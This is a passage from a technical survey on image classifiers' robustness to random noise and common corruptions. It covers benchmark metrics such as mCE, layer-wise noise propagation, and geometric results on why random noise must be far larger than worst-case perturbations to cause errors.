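# Robustness of Neural Networks to Non-Adversarial Noise, and the Effect of Lipschitz Control and Ensemble Diversification

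## What non-adversarial noise is and how robustness to it is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "submarine". Most are neural networks, which compute the label through many simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the numerical weights used in these steps until the network correctly labels a large set of example pictures. A network that does well on clean test pictures often does much worse when the pictures have sensor noise, blur, snow or compression damage, sometimes at levels that people barely notice. Researchers call such disturbances non-adversarial because nobody chose them to fool the network.

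Two common methods for making neural networks more robust are Lipschitz control, which limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes, and ensemble diversification, which combines networks trained to behave differently in the hope that they will not all fail on the same image. Much of the work on both methods focused on adversarial attacks, so their value against ordinary noise has to be assessed separately. That assessment depends a good deal on what counts as noise and how robustness is measured.

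### The classifier as a function

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one for each color value of each pixel. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three color channels, so we can treat it as a point in 3,072-dimensional space. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, write the classifier as a function $f$ that maps a point $x$ to a list of scores, one per class. The score of class $k$ is $f_k(x)$, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score.

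Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test pictures that the network labels correctly. A picture's margin is the gap between the score of its correct class and the highest other score. If a network gave a picture of a panda scores of 7 for "panda", 4 for "indri" (a lemur) and 1 for "poodle", the margin would be 3. To change the label, noise would have to close that gap or the gap of 6 between "panda" and "poodle". The points where two classes tie, $f_i(x) = f_j(x)$, form the decision boundary between them. A perturbation causes an error when it moves a correctly classified picture across such a boundary.

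The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the largest factor by which $f$ can multiply the distance between any two inputs. *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) expresses it as the smallest $L$ for which $\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x-x'\|_2$ for every pair of inputs, where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is straight-line length.

An ensemble is a set of networks, called its members, that all receive the same picture. A fixed rule, usually an average or a vote, combines their outputs into one answer. The members' diversity is the degree to which they make mistakes on different pictures. Diversity matters because the ensemble can correct one member's mistake only if enough of the others get that picture right.

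### One panda, three kinds of disturbance

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compares random and adversarial perturbations of a photograph of a panda, using a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The random perturbations were Gaussian noise, an independent random number added to every color value and drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 0.08. The length of such a perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, was typically 31.4. The network classified about one noisy copy in a thousand as "miniature poodle". A deliberate search for a particular wrong class found an error at a distance of 0.189 from the clean photograph, and a search that accepted any wrong class found "indri" at 0.024. The random perturbation was about 1,300 times as long as this last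 one but rarely caused an error. This disparity comes from the geometry of spaces with very many dimensions.

The perturbation of length 31.4 is random noise, drawn from a fixed distribution without regard to the model. The two short ones are worst-case, or adversarial, perturbations, which are changes of limited size computed to make this particular model err. A corruption is any non-adversarial degradation of an input. Corruptions include random noise, as well as the fog or motion blur that would appear if the panda were photographed through fog or with a shaking camera. Fog is not tuned to the network, but it washes out contrast over whole regions of the picture instead of shifting each pixel independently.

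Some papers also call blur, fog and pixelation "noise". This report uses the word only for random noise, such as Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise, and refers to fog and blur as corruptions.

### High and low spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is the standard way to describe the difference between fog and noise. Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and represent features such as the brightness of a sky or the rough layout of light and dark. High-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and represent edges and fine texture.

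Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, computed the frequency spectra of natural images and corruptions. For each corruption, they subtracted the clean image from the corrupted one and averaged the spectrum of the difference over the CIFAR-10 validation images. Natural images are concentrated in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so relative to a natural image it is a high-frequency disturbance. Many blurs remove or alter the high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect the low ones.

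A neural network can rely on fine, high-frequency detail that its users do not know is there, and noise alters that detail. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on images containing only high frequencies, the models reached about 50% accuracy from detail nearly invisible to people. Models restricted to low frequencies exceeded 30% accuracy on images that looked like simple globs of color.

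### Two measures of robustness

Both of the usual formal measures start from the error set $E$, the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Let $p$ be the distribution of natural pictures and $q$ the distribution of the same pictures after a random corruption. Ford and colleagues define

$$\text{corruption robustness} = \mathbb{P}_{x\sim q}\,[\,x \notin E\,], \qquad \text{adversarial robustness} = \mathbb{P}_{x\sim p}\,[\,d(x,E) > \varepsilon\,].$$

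The left-hand quantity is the probability that a randomly corrupted picture is classified correctly, which depends on how much of the neighborhood around a clean picture is misclassified. The right-hand quantity is the probability that no error lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a clean picture, where $d(x,E)$ is the distance from the clean picture $x$ to the nearest error.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines probabilistic robustness for a single picture as the probability that the prediction stays correct under a perturbation drawn from a stated distribution. For the panda, the known "poodle" errors lower this probability by only 0.1 percentage points under Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08, although the picture fails the worst-case criterion for every $\varepsilon$ above 0.024. *PRBench* argues that the probabilistic view suits many applications better, because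 their users need the risk of error to be acceptably low, not zero. That seems right for a camera in bad light, but probabilistic robustness is a poor guide where somebody is trying to cause the error.

A guarantee that no error lies within $\varepsilon$ of a picture also covers noise that moves the picture no farther than $\varepsilon$, but the length of the noise and $\varepsilon$ rarely match. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) attacked ImageNet models with perturbations of length at most 0.1 or 0.5, whereas modest Gaussian noise moved the panda picture by 31.4. A guarantee at either of those radii does not directly apply to noise that large.

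The probability of error under noise is also easier to estimate than the distance to the nearest error. Researchers can estimate the probability by drawing many noisy copies of an input and counting the errors. Finding the exact distance is computationally intractable for networks of realistic size, so researchers run an attack instead. A common one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the picture in small steps, each chosen to increase the model's loss, while keeping the total change within a set limit. Any error PGD finds gives an upper bound on this distance, but a better attack might find errors that PGD misses. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack, is therefore meaningful only when the attack is named.

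Both definitions assume that the correct label stays the same after the perturbation. This is a safe assumption for very small perturbations, but it can fail under heavy corruption. For example, *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image models, leaves out the strongest corruption level because the damage often hides the object completely.

### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the two test sets used for most published corruption results. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of computer-generated corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every image. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Four additional corruption types, one per family, are provided so that researchers can tune a method without using the types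 that count toward the score.

| Family | Types in the main score | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic deformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

The noise types imitate noise that has physical causes. Gaussian noise appears in low light. Shot noise arises because light arrives in discrete packets, and impulse noise, a color version of salt-and-pepper noise, can result from bit errors. Speckle noise tends to be larger where the pixel is brighter. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to train on data other than the test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles corruptions that were absent from its training data.

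The simplest score is corruption accuracy, the share of corrupted pictures classified correctly, averaged over severities and types. For ImageNet-C the customary score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let $E_{s,c}$ be the model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error compares the model with AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

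The mCE is the average of the 15 values, as a percentage, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 80 on Gaussian noise, meaning it made 80% as many errors as AlexNet. Its mCE was 76.7. SqueezeNet, a compact network, made slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean pictures but had an mCE of 104.4.

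A network can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on clean pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error from its corrupted error before dividing. ResNet-50 had a better mCE than AlexNet but a worse relative mCE, 105.0, because it lost more accuracy to corruption. It was still more accurate than AlexNet on corrupted pictures. AlexNet had less accuracy to lose because it already misclassified 43.5% of clean pictures.

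Taori and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two models. Under a shift in the data, one falls from 80% to 75% accuracy and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is still better on the shifted pictures, but its accuracy fell almost three times as much. To account for this, they fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts shifted accuracy from clean accuracy across many ordinary models, and credit a method only with what it achieves beyond the prediction, $\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}})$. They add that a method should also raise shifted accuracy, because it can beat the curve while making the model worse on both test sets. Most papers report something simpler. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses the robustness gap, which is clean accuracy minus corrupted accuracy, alongside mCE. Its tables also show that ordinary training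 choices have a large effect. A modern training recipe alone lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 66.5, and ConvNeXt-base, a newer network, reached 53.6.

### How fragile the numbers are

In 2019 Ford and colleagues found that image compression in the ImageNet-C files can distort measurements of robustness to noise. They trained Inception v3, an ImageNet network, on pictures with added Gaussian noise. When they generated the most severe Gaussian noise in memory and fed the result straight to the network, it classified 57% of the pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 10% on the released ImageNet-C files for the same corruption and severity. Those files are lightly compressed JPEGs, which discard some detail to save space, and the effects of the compression are hard for a person to see. For one noisy picture of a space shuttle, compression changed the network's prediction from "space shuttle"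 with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%.

The effect distorts comparisons between models as well as single scores. Training on noise raised accuracy under Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities, from 40.3% to 67.5% when the noise was applied in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the JPEG files. On fog, the noise-trained network was six points less accurate than the ordinary one when the fog was applied in memory, but both scored about 52% on the files. CIFAR-10-C does not have this defect, because its creators released it as uncompressed arrays of numbers.

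Papers still use ImageNet-C in different ways, so two can report results on it without sharing a single test condition. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) noted that different groups had prepared the dataset slightly differently. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) applies the corruptions in memory to 5,000 images, at severity 5 only, while *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5.

The same severity level is not equally difficult across corruption types either. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, built their own suite of ten corruptions and calibrated the five levels with standard measures of image quality. At the highest level, their three ImageNet models still had only 5% to 9% accuracy under Gaussian noise, but 47% to 54% when patches of the image were masked out. An average over types therefore depends heavily on which types the suite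 includes, and a method that helps only with noise will score better on a suite with more types of noise.

A high score on a corruption benchmark may not indicate robustness to other changes in the data. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic corruptions predicted robustness to naturally occurring changes weakly at best. The corruptions are also no longer new to the largest models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that picture collections gathered from the web already contain plenty of blur, noise and JPEG damage, so a model trained on them may do well on ImageNet-C because its training data included similar corruptions. They replaced the old corruptions with six deliberately artificial ones, such as mosaics of other pictures, and found that the best models now match or beat the best human observers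 even on these. Experiments on Lipschitz control and ensembles usually use small networks trained from scratch on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. The corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are still mostly new to such networks, so the test still measures what its designers intended.

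## How much accuracy noise costs, and where in the network the damage arises

An ordinarily trained classifier can lose more than half of its accuracy to corruption. Yang and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. It labeled 69.2% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 32.9% of ImageNet-C pictures, averaged over all corruption types and severities. Strong noise does far more damage than this average suggests. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues measured accuracies below 10% under heavy Gaussian noise.

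Newer networks lose less accuracy under noise. Yang and colleagues report that, under Gaussian noise, a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe made 67.5% as many errors as AlexNet and ConvNeXt-base made 50.0%, compared with 80% for the original ResNet-50. Progress has varied by corruption. ConvNeXt-base made 72.6% as many errors as AlexNet under frosted-glass blur, but 39.4% under contrast changes. These ratios measure improvement since 2012 and can't be used to tell which corruption reduces accuracy most, because AlexNet's own error rate varies between corruptions.

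### Current image encoders

Many current systems keep the weights of a large pretrained network fixed and train only a linear classifier, called a probe, on its internal features. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on 15 vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for one network from each of four families, all with 307 million weights. ViT learned from labeled pictures, DINOv2 and DINOv3 from unlabeled ones, and AIMv2 by predicting pictures and text piece by piece. The corruptions are at the highest severity.

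| Network | Clean | Contrast | Motion blur | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 94.9% | 90.2% | 79.5% | 74.5% |
| DINOv2 | 99.0% | 96.1% | 87.4% | 85.3% |
| DINOv3 | 98.8% | 95.6% | 87.5% | 88.4% |
| AIMv2 | 98.1% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 76.2% |

Speckle noise lowered accuracy by 10 to 22 percentage points. Even DINOv3, which lost the least, made almost ten times as many errors as on clean pictures. AIMv2 matched DINOv3 under motion blur but lost twice as much accuracy under speckle noise, so robustness to one corruption is a poor predictor of robustness to another. The figures measure robustness only if the probes were trained without corrupted pictures, as in the paper's separate experiment on severity. If these probes were trained on corrupted pictures, probes trained only on clean ones would probably lose more accuracy.

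*DINOv3* (2025) reports that its own model also did well on ImageNet-C, where it was the most robust of the encoders compared. Li and colleagues found that large models pretrained on web pictures lost little accuracy on ImageNet-C even as severity rose, although the models had only 16 broad classes to choose from. Unfamiliar distortions still reduced accuracy greatly. The accuracy of a very large vision transformer fell from 99.8% on clean pictures to 45.2% when small tiles of other pictures made up the image, and to 24.6% when patches of other pictures covered parts of it.

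### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model answers written questions about pictures. It can answer some questions from the text alone, which hides part of the damage to its vision. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) therefore also tested its models with the picture removed. It used 11 models with downloadable weights and 4 billion to 30 billion parameters. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test of visual understanding, the nine models in the main comparison answered 85% to 91% of the questions correctly with clean pictures. Without pictures, they scored 47 percentage points lower on average, which is roughly the loss to expect from a corruption that destroys the picture completely.

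The next table gives the points of MMBench accuracy lost at low, medium and high severity, averaged over three models in each family.

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 / 0.4 / 6.1 | 0.6 / 1.6 / 13.0 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
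| Zoom blur | 0.6 / 4.7 / 10.9 | 1.6 / 7.2 / 13.4 |
| Elastic deformation | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| Upsampling | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |

Severe shot noise removed about a tenth of the score the Qwen models gain from seeing the picture, and about a quarter for the InternVL models. Gemma 3 lost 12.9 points and the Molmo2 models lost 5.6. Corruptions that bend or resample the picture did far more damage to every family. Frosted-glass blur did the most harm at its mildest setting, an anomaly that has no established explanation. Each model answered only 869 questions, so a one-point difference is about nine answers and means little.

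Reasoning before answering did not make large accuracy losses less common in the Qwen models. When the models answered directly, 3.5% of the corrupted settings lowered MMBench accuracy by more than 10 points. The share was 5.6% when a prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 4.1% for versions trained to reason.

Noise was also among the milder corruptions in smaller tests of other models. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Phi-3-Vision's accuracy on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about pictures, fell from 45.2% to 42.0% under Gaussian noise and to 32.5% under motion blur. Motion blur cut accuracy on questions about charts and figures from 57.6% to 27.9%, probably because small labels became unreadable, but did not reduce accuracy on geometry problems. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), a multimodal model's accuracy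 on questions about photographs fell from 59.3% at the mildest of three levels of Gaussian noise to 58.3% at the strongest. With Gaussian blur, it fell from 59.3% at the mildest level to 55.3% at the strongest.

The main gap in this evidence is the lack of random-noise tests on the leading closed models. Saxena and colleagues tested no closed models. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which their makers have since replaced, but did not include random noise among the distortions. The losses of 5 to 13 points under severe shot noise were measured only on mid-sized open models, and the largest current models may do better or worse.

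### People and networks

In early comparisons, people did much better than neural networks on degraded images. Ford and colleagues called networks "distinctly subhuman" on Gaussian noise, citing a 2017 comparison of the two by Dodge and Karam. Geirhos and colleagues also found people well ahead in 2018.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with 19 people, who saw each distorted picture for 2.5 seconds and sorted it into one of 16 classes. The best model clearly beat the best person on three of the six distortions. On the other three they were close, and people beat every model when the picture consisted of strongly bent vertical lines. None of these distortions is random noise, so the experiment does not show that networks now outperform people on noise. That is plausible because current models lose little accuracy under noise, but confirming it would require a direct comparison.

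People and networks can be equally accurate and still misclassify different pictures. Li and colleagues measured how much their errors overlapped, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and found values from 0 to 0.4. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) ranks distortions by how much they reduce human accuracy, and finds that models combining vision and language resembled people most consistently. Vision transformers resembled people more than convolutional networks did under mild distortions, but less under severe ones.

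### How noise passes through the layers

Suppose a picture carries Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A filter in the first layer multiplies a few neighboring pixel values by fixed weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ and adds the results. This step is linear, so noise values $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_k$ simply add $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$ to the output. When the noise values are independent, this extra term has standard deviation

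$$s = \sigma\sqrt{w_1^2 + \dots + w_k^2}.$$

A filter that averages nine pixels has nine weights of $1/9$, so $s = \sigma/3$ and most of the noise cancels. An edge filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbor has weights of $1$ and $-1$, so $s \approx 1.41\sigma$ and the noise grows. In a smooth patch of sky, the edge filter's clean output is close to zero, so nearly all of its actual output is noise.

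Many networks then set negative outputs to zero. This removes the negative half of the noise and raises its average from 0 to $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4s$. With $\sigma = 0.08$, the noise level in the panda example, the edge filter's average output in the sky becomes about 0.045, so the next layer receives signs of faint edges all over the sky. Averaging over a larger area reduces the random scatter in this signal but not the upward shift. Later layers combine many such changes, and the label changes if their total effect on the scores closes the margin.

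A vision transformer begins in a similar way, with weighted sums over whole patches. A patch of 16 × 16 color pixels contains 768 numbers, so independent noise can largely cancel in each sum. Bending or resampling the picture changes the pixels of a patch together, so those changes don't cancel in the same way. Saxena and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that this sensitivity of patches to spatial changes explains why their models withstood noise better than elastic deformation.

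### Where stable features become scarce

Yang and colleagues measured how strongly individual features respond to corruption at different depths. They passed a clean picture $x$ and its corrupted version $h(x)$ through an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and compared the resulting values $z$ and $\hat z$ of each feature:

$$D = \frac{\|z-\hat z\|}{\|x-h(x)\|}.$$

The bars denote a normalized length, and a feature counts as robust if $D$ is below a chosen threshold $\gamma$. The ratio resembles a Lipschitz constant, but it measures the response to one particular corruption, not the largest possible one.

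The share of robust features fell from the first stage of the network to the fifth, and again from the fifth to the ninth, under Gaussian noise, fog and the other ImageNet-C corruptions. Comparing depths with one threshold is fair only if the normalization removes differences in scale between layers. A large $D$ does not prove that a feature causes errors, because later layers might not use it.

To test whether unstable features matter, Yang and colleagues ranked the filters in the network's first stage by their average $D$. They then switched off either the more stable or the less stable half and retrained a linear classifier on clean images. Under all 15 corruptions, the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy was smaller in the networks that kept the stable half than in those that kept the unstable half. This is good evidence that early instability contributes to the damage, though a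 smaller gap can also reflect lower clean accuracy, as it did for AlexNet.

Odonnat and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained linear probes on clean CIFAR-10 features from every layer and tested them on five corruption types. As severity rose, the most useful features came from earlier layers. But moving the probe recovered only a little accuracy. For the ViT in the table above, the best location raised accuracy under speckle noise from 74.5% to 78.0%, about a sixth of the accuracy lost to the noise. For DINOv3 the gain was half a point. The researchers picked the best location using the test results, so even these gains are optimistic. Later layers seem to add to the damage, but much of it is already in the earlier features, at least in a form that a linear classifier cannot undo.

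Corruption also changes how a network arranges pictures in its final feature space. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work by Bao and colleagues on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. As the corruption grew more severe, the features of different classes moved closer together, which makes the classes harder to separate. Features within each class also moved closer together, which partly offsets the harm.

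In a multimodal language model, damage at earlier stages may not show in the answer. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) compared the effect of corruption at several stages, from the image encoder to the written response. The response appeared to be the most robust stage, but mainly because much of the visual information did not reach it even when the picture was clean.

### Suppress and Diversify

Yang and colleagues turned their findings into a training method, also called Suppress and Diversify, which acts on the filters of the first stage:

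1. After each of the first few passes through the training data, the method compares the filters' outputs on clean and corrupted pictures. It stores the set with the best score, which rewards stability and favors filters from later passes because these tend to distinguish classes better.
2. It keeps the more stable half of the stored filters and replaces the others with altered copies of that half, made by shuffling the filters' channels and then flipping or transposing them.
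3. It puts the new set into the network and holds it fixed while the other layers train as usual.

The finished network needs no extra computation. For ResNet-18, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 32.9% to 34.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 69.2% to 68.6%. Selecting stable filters without adding altered copies gave 33.5%. All eight repetitions with different random seeds beat the baseline, scoring between 34.2% and 37.6%. In a comparison with other training methods, the gain was larger, from 39.2% to 42.7%.

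The method worked best at the start of the network. Applying it at the deepest position tested gave an ImageNet-C accuracy of 30.6%, lower than that of the untreated network. This supports the idea that stopping unstable features early works better than repairing their effects later.

The gains also varied by corruption. For ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe, errors under Gaussian noise fell from 67.5% to 57.0% of AlexNet's, but errors under fog rose from 48.8% to 52.5%. The method chooses filters using images with added noise and altered contrast, so noise is not entirely new to it. That probably explains only part of the benefit, because choosing filters with general-purpose image changes instead, such as random color shifts, still raised ResNet-18's average to between 33.2% and 34.7%. An improvement of two to four points is small compared with the 36 points that ResNet-18 lost to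 corruption.

### Real and simulated sensor noise

Nearly all the losses above come from simulated corruptions. ImageNet-C adds noise to a finished photograph, but in a camera the noise enters earlier, in the sensor reading. In a common model, a reading with clean brightness $x$ has noise variance $ax+b$, where $ax$ comes from shot noise, which grows with brightness, and $b$ comes from the electronics. The camera's software then turns the reading into a picture, so the noise in the final photograph depends on both the sensor and this processing (*Pseudo-ISP*, 2021).

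Camera processing often mixes neighboring pixels, so their noise becomes correlated. If the noise in every pair of nine pixels has correlation $\rho$, a filter that averages them leaves noise of standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{(1+8\rho)/9}$. For $\rho = 0.3$ this is $0.61\sigma$, compared with $0.33\sigma$ for independent noise. A network that performs well on simulated independent noise may therefore do worse on camera noise of the same strength.

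In denoising research, the difference between simulated and real noise can change which method is best. *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs* (2017) used pairs of nearly clean and noisy photographs taken with four consumer cameras. Several newer algorithms that had seemed better than the older BM3D on simulated Gaussian noise did worse than it on the real photographs. Careful simulation can narrow this difference. In *SNIC* (2025), adding noise recorded in the dark brought simulated pictures closer to real ones for the iPhone sensors, but made no measurable difference for some other cameras.

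There is less evidence for classifiers. *Image Classification in the Dark using Quanta Image Sensors* (2020) trained a network on simulated noise matched to its sensor, including differences between individual pixels, and tested it on 150 real pictures taken at five light levels. In an example at the two darkest levels shown, only the paper's combination of sensor and method gave the right label, so training on well-matched simulated noise can carry over to a real sensor. A direct test would compare one classifier's accuracy on real low-light photographs and on simulated versions of the same scenes, but such published results appear scarce.

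Improvements under simulated corruptions may not carry over to real weather, which is a further reason for caution. Yang and colleagues applied their method to six networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Under simulated corruptions, all six improved by 3.0 to 6.3 points on a standard measure of overlap between predicted and correct regions. On real photographs of fog, night, rain and snow, four changed by at most 0.3 points in either direction, and the other two gained 1.6 and 3.8 points.

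## Why random noise must be much larger than a chosen perturbation to cause an error

A linear classifier is enough to explain most of why the panda photograph withstood such large random noise. Its scores are weighted sums of the pixel values, so its decision boundaries are flat and a short calculation gives the effect of noise. Neural networks have curved boundaries, and researchers have tested how well the calculation applies to them.

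### Noise at a flat boundary

For two classes, let $g(x) = u\cdot x + c$ be the correct class's score minus the other's. For a correctly classified picture, $g(x)$ is the margin. Gaussian noise $\delta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the margin by $u\cdot\delta$. This change is a weighted sum of independent noise values, so it is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma\|u\|$. An error occurs when the noise lowers the margin by more than $g(x)$.

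The shortest way to the boundary runs in the direction opposite to $u$, where each unit of length lowers the margin by $\|u\|$. The distance from the picture to the boundary is therefore $D = g(x)/\|u\|$, and

$$\mathbb{P}[\text{error}] = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{g(x)}{\sigma\|u\|}\right) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is below $t$. If the boundary is at distance $\sigma$, 15.9% of noisy copies cross it. At $2\sigma$ the share is 2.3%, and at $3\sigma$ it is 0.13%.

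This formula does not include the number of dimensions, $d$, because only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that part has standard deviation $\sigma$ however many color values the picture has. But the squared length of the whole noise vector is a sum of $d$ terms that average $\sigma^2$ each, so the noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$.

Ford and colleagues turn the formula around to get the distance from the error rate $\mu$:

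$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$, then $D = 2.33 \times 0.1 \approx 0.23$. The table compares this distance with the length of the noise. Ford and colleagues give the first two cases, and the third applies the same formula to a common ImageNet image size.

| Color values in the picture | Distance to nearest error | Typical noise length | Ratio |
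|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 | 5.54 | 24 |
| 150,528 (224 × 224 pixels) | 0.23 | 38.8 | 167 |

Almost all of the random noise's additional length runs parallel to the decision boundary, so it does not move the input closer to an error, whereas an attacker points the whole perturbation directly at the boundary.

Sensor noise affects every pixel, so a picture with more pixels has a longer noise vector at the same $\sigma$. A large ratio in the last column therefore doesn't show that a classifier is robust to noise, since all three classifiers in the table have the same error rate. Noise is less likely to cause an error when the distance $D$ is large compared with $\sigma$.

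### The square-root law

The ratio of the noise's length to that of the worst-case perturbation grows with $\sqrt d$. If an error rate of 1% is acceptable, $\sigma$ can be as large as $D/2.33$, and the noise can be about $0.43\sqrt d$ times as long as the worst-case perturbation. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved an early version of this result for linear classifiers, using noise of fixed length in a random direction. At an error rate of 1%, their bounds put the ratio between $0.31\sqrt d$ and $1.07\sqrt d$.

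One example uses pictures that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, with the vertical-line pictures very slightly brighter. A linear classifier that adds up all the pixel values labels every picture correctly, although it ignores the direction of the line. At 50 × 50 pixels, with a brightness offset of 0.002 per pixel, every picture is 0.1 from the boundary. Changing every pixel by 0.002 in the same direction is enough to reach the boundary, while random noise has to be at least 15 times as long as that change to cause errors in 1% of cases.

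In 2016 Fawzi and colleagues extended the law to curved boundaries and to perturbations that are only partly random. They pick a random direction and measure how far a picture must move along it, forward or backward, before the label changes. In $d$ dimensions, a step in a random direction typically changes the picture's distance from a flat boundary by only about $1/\sqrt d$ of the step's length, so the picture must move a distance of order $\sqrt d\,D$, where $D$ is its distance from the boundary. The required distance varies a lot between directions, because some run almost parallel to the boundary.

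Their intermediate case is an attacker who can use only a random subspace, meaning all combinations of $m$ randomly chosen directions. The attacker picks the best perturbation within it. On average, each of $d$ perpendicular directions contains a share $1/d$ of the squared length of $u$, so the subspace contains a share $m/d$. The part of $u$ inside the subspace then has length of about $\sqrt{m/d}\,\|u\|$. Moving along that part lowers the margin more slowly by the same factor, and the shortest successful perturbation has a length of about

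$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;D.$$

An attacker who can search only 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation $\sqrt{100} = 10$ times as long as the worst-case one. For CIFAR-10, that means searching about 31 dimensions instead of 3,072. A single random direction would require a perturbation about 55 times as long. On a 224 × 224 picture, the factor for a single random direction rises to about 390, but the factor for 1% of the dimensions is still 10. Since the worst-case perturbation is often far too small to see, one ten times as long may also be invisible.

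Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated this by allowing only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", in various sizes and positions. The resulting subspace had about 1/228 of the full dimension, which gives a factor of 15. The added words were too faint to see, but the network labeled the picture "pineapple". This subspace was not random, so the example only suggests that the law also holds approximately for structured patterns.

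### How flat the boundary has to be

A network's decision boundary can curve, and the law holds only if the boundary is nearly flat over the distance that the noise covers. To measure curvature, Fawzi and colleagues take each point on the boundary and find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. The smallest radius of all these balls, $R$, measures how sharply the boundary bends. For a flat boundary, $R$ is infinite.

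Their condition for the $\sqrt{d/m}$ law is roughly

$$R \;\ge\; 5\,\frac{d}{m}\,D,$$

with an extra constant that is close to 1 unless $m$ is small. A little geometry explains it. A perturbation of length $\sqrt{d/m}\,D$ travels mostly sideways. Over a sideways distance $L$, a surface of radius $R$ departs from its tangent plane by about $L^2/2R$. At the smallest permitted radius, this departure is $D/10$, so the boundary is still nearly where a flat one would be.

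For subspaces with 1% of the dimensions, the radius $R$ must be at least 500 times the distance to the boundary. Purely random noise is the case $m = 1$, where the condition is much stricter. On CIFAR-10, the radius must exceed 15,000 times that distance. Fawzi and colleagues did not measure $R$, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. They drew two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which looked almost straight. In one of the settings, the curvature seen in the slices satisfied the condition for subspaces with a thousandth of the dimensions. This is encouraging but leaves the case of pure noise open. The condition is sufficient for the law but may not be necessary.

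The condition fails in several known cases:

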